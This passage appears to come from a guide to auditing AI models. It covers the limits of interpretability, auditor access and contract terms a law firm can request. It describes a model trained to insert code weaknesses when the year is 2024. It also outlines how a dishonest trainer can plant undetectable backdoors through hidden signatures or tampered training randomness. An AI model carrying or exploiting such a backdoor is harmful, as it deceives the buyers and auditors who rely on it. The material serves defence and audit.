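Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, credits the field with extracting recognisable concepts from models, tracing some of the calculations behind particular answers, and changing behaviour by altering internal values. One of the field's clearest successes involves a model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the year was 2023 and insert weaknesses when it was 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove the fault, but probes could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

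Finding a known fault is much easier than showing that a model has none. If researchers examine 30 per cent of a model's calculations and find no sign of deception, there may still be deception in the other 70 per cent. In practice they often can't say what percentage they have examined. With many tools, researchers also study a simpler stand-in for the model, which may compute the same outputs differently.

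Even explanations of simple systems can turn out to be incomplete. In 2023, researchers published an account of how small networks had learned a type of abstract algebra. A second team disputed it in 2024 and proposed another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. Commercial models are much larger. One current method takes thousands of hours on specialised chips for a model with 9 billion weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 300 times as many.

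Barez and colleagues say that internal analysis is most needed for uncovering hidden intentions, verifying that an ability is absent, and giving guarantees that hold beyond the tested inputs. Current methods can help with the first, but they can't yet do the other two for a leading commercial model. Auditors who report finding no deceptive mechanism should therefore state which parts of the model they examined and with what tools.

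### Flaws that nobody can find

Better tools won't remove every limit on testing. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that a dishonest maker can hide some flaws from any practical test. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company builds in a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key turn a refusal into an approval by changing a few digits of the application.

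Their first construction works for any such program and uses digital signatures, the technique that lets a computer check who sent a message. It works roughly like this:

1. The company adds a check to the program that looks for a valid signature hidden in the small details of each application, such as the last digits of the loan amount.
2. If there is no valid signature, the program gives its normal answer.
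3. If there is one, the program gives the opposite answer.
4. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so the bank could test applications for centuries without finding one that triggers the backdoor.

This is worse than having two systems that agree on every test in a fixed set, because the tester can choose any inputs and still has no realistic chance of finding one that exposes the difference.

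A tester who had the weights might notice the added check. The second construction prevents this for two simple kinds of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer. The company trains the model on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. No efficient method can then distinguish the result from an honestly trained model, even with the finished weights and all the training data.

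Both proofs concern programs that sort inputs into categories. They assume a malicious trainer and rely on mathematical problems that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time. The stronger result, about inspection with the weights, doesn't extend to large language models and isn't evidence that any commercial model has such a flaw. It does mean that inspection can't completely replace trust in whoever trained the model.

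A buyer can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise to each input can work if the buyer knows roughly how large the secret changes that trigger the backdoor are. In the law firm's case, a seller who can edit the contract and wants a clause overlooked would have a motive to use a backdoor. Converting every file to plain text with standard spacing would destroy a signal hidden in the layout, but not one hidden in the choice of words. The firm would be better protected if a model from an unrelated maker also read the loan agreements.

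### Who gets deeper access

A closed model's maker gives its own staff the deepest access, which is how Anthropic could estimate how often Claude recognises a test. In early 2024, according to Casper and colleagues, the known outside audits of leading closed models had all been black-box, apart from limited documents. Government institutes and contracted evaluators can negotiate for more access, but what they get still depends largely on the maker.

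The law is beginning to change this. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found in February that most risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions were making some practices legal requirements. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself. These evaluations may eventually produce findings that a law firm can read, but they don't give the firm its own access.

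Makers object that auditors could leak the weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard:

- **Technical:** auditors use a special API like the one Charnock and colleagues describe. They can develop an analysis on a mock model first, then submit it to run on the real one.
- **Physical:** auditors work in a secure room on the maker's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites.
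- **Legal:** auditors accept confidentiality terms and rules against conflicts of interest, as financial auditors do.

They add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. This is a good but incomplete answer to the fear of theft. An auditor could reconstruct the weights from some internal values, and nobody has yet designed an API that is both secure and flexible enough for every analysis.

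Cost is a harder objection. Someone has to build the special API or host the visitors, and skilled auditors are scarce. A thorough audit might also find something embarrassing or expose makers to legal claims, and no safeguard can remove that risk. Casper and colleagues therefore expect makers to keep limiting access unless the law requires more.

### What an ordinary buyer can put in a contract

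A law firm can ask for terms that keep its own test results valid for longer, though it won't get a secure room at the maker's offices. If a small customer has to accept the standard agreement, it should compare the terms that different makers and resellers already offer.

| Term to ask for | Why the firm needs it | What it doesn't solve |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before changes to the model, hidden instructions, filters or default settings | Time to rerun the 300 contracts | Faults that the maker hasn't noticed |
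| A fixed version until an agreed date, with a period when old and new versions both run | The tested model stays in use, and the firm can compare it with its replacement | Changes to hardware or to software around the model |
| A log entry for each request, with the version, settings and any action by a filter | The firm can find out which live contracts a fault affected | Errors that leave no trace in the log |
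| The maker's own test results, including how many versions it tried | Weak spots to test for, and a way to judge whether the maker published only its best score | Tests that the maker didn't run |
| The date on which the training data ends, and a promise not to train on the firm's files | The comparison of older and newer contracts, and protection for the answer key | The firm can't verify either one |

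Notice of changes and a fixed version matter most to this firm, because its evidence covers only one version of one service. If it can get only one, it should choose the fixed version, because notice on Friday of a change on Monday leaves no time to test 300 contracts.

The log has to be detailed enough to act on. Suppose the maker announces that a fault affected some requests for three days in March. With a full log, the firm can pick out the 40 contracts it sent in that period and have lawyers reread them, when it might otherwise have to reread everything from that month.

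A maker may also offer a report from an outside auditor. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had and what methods they used, so the firm should ask about both, and about how long the auditors spent. It should also ask whether they tested their methods on models with known faults, and on models without any to see how often the methods raise false alarms.
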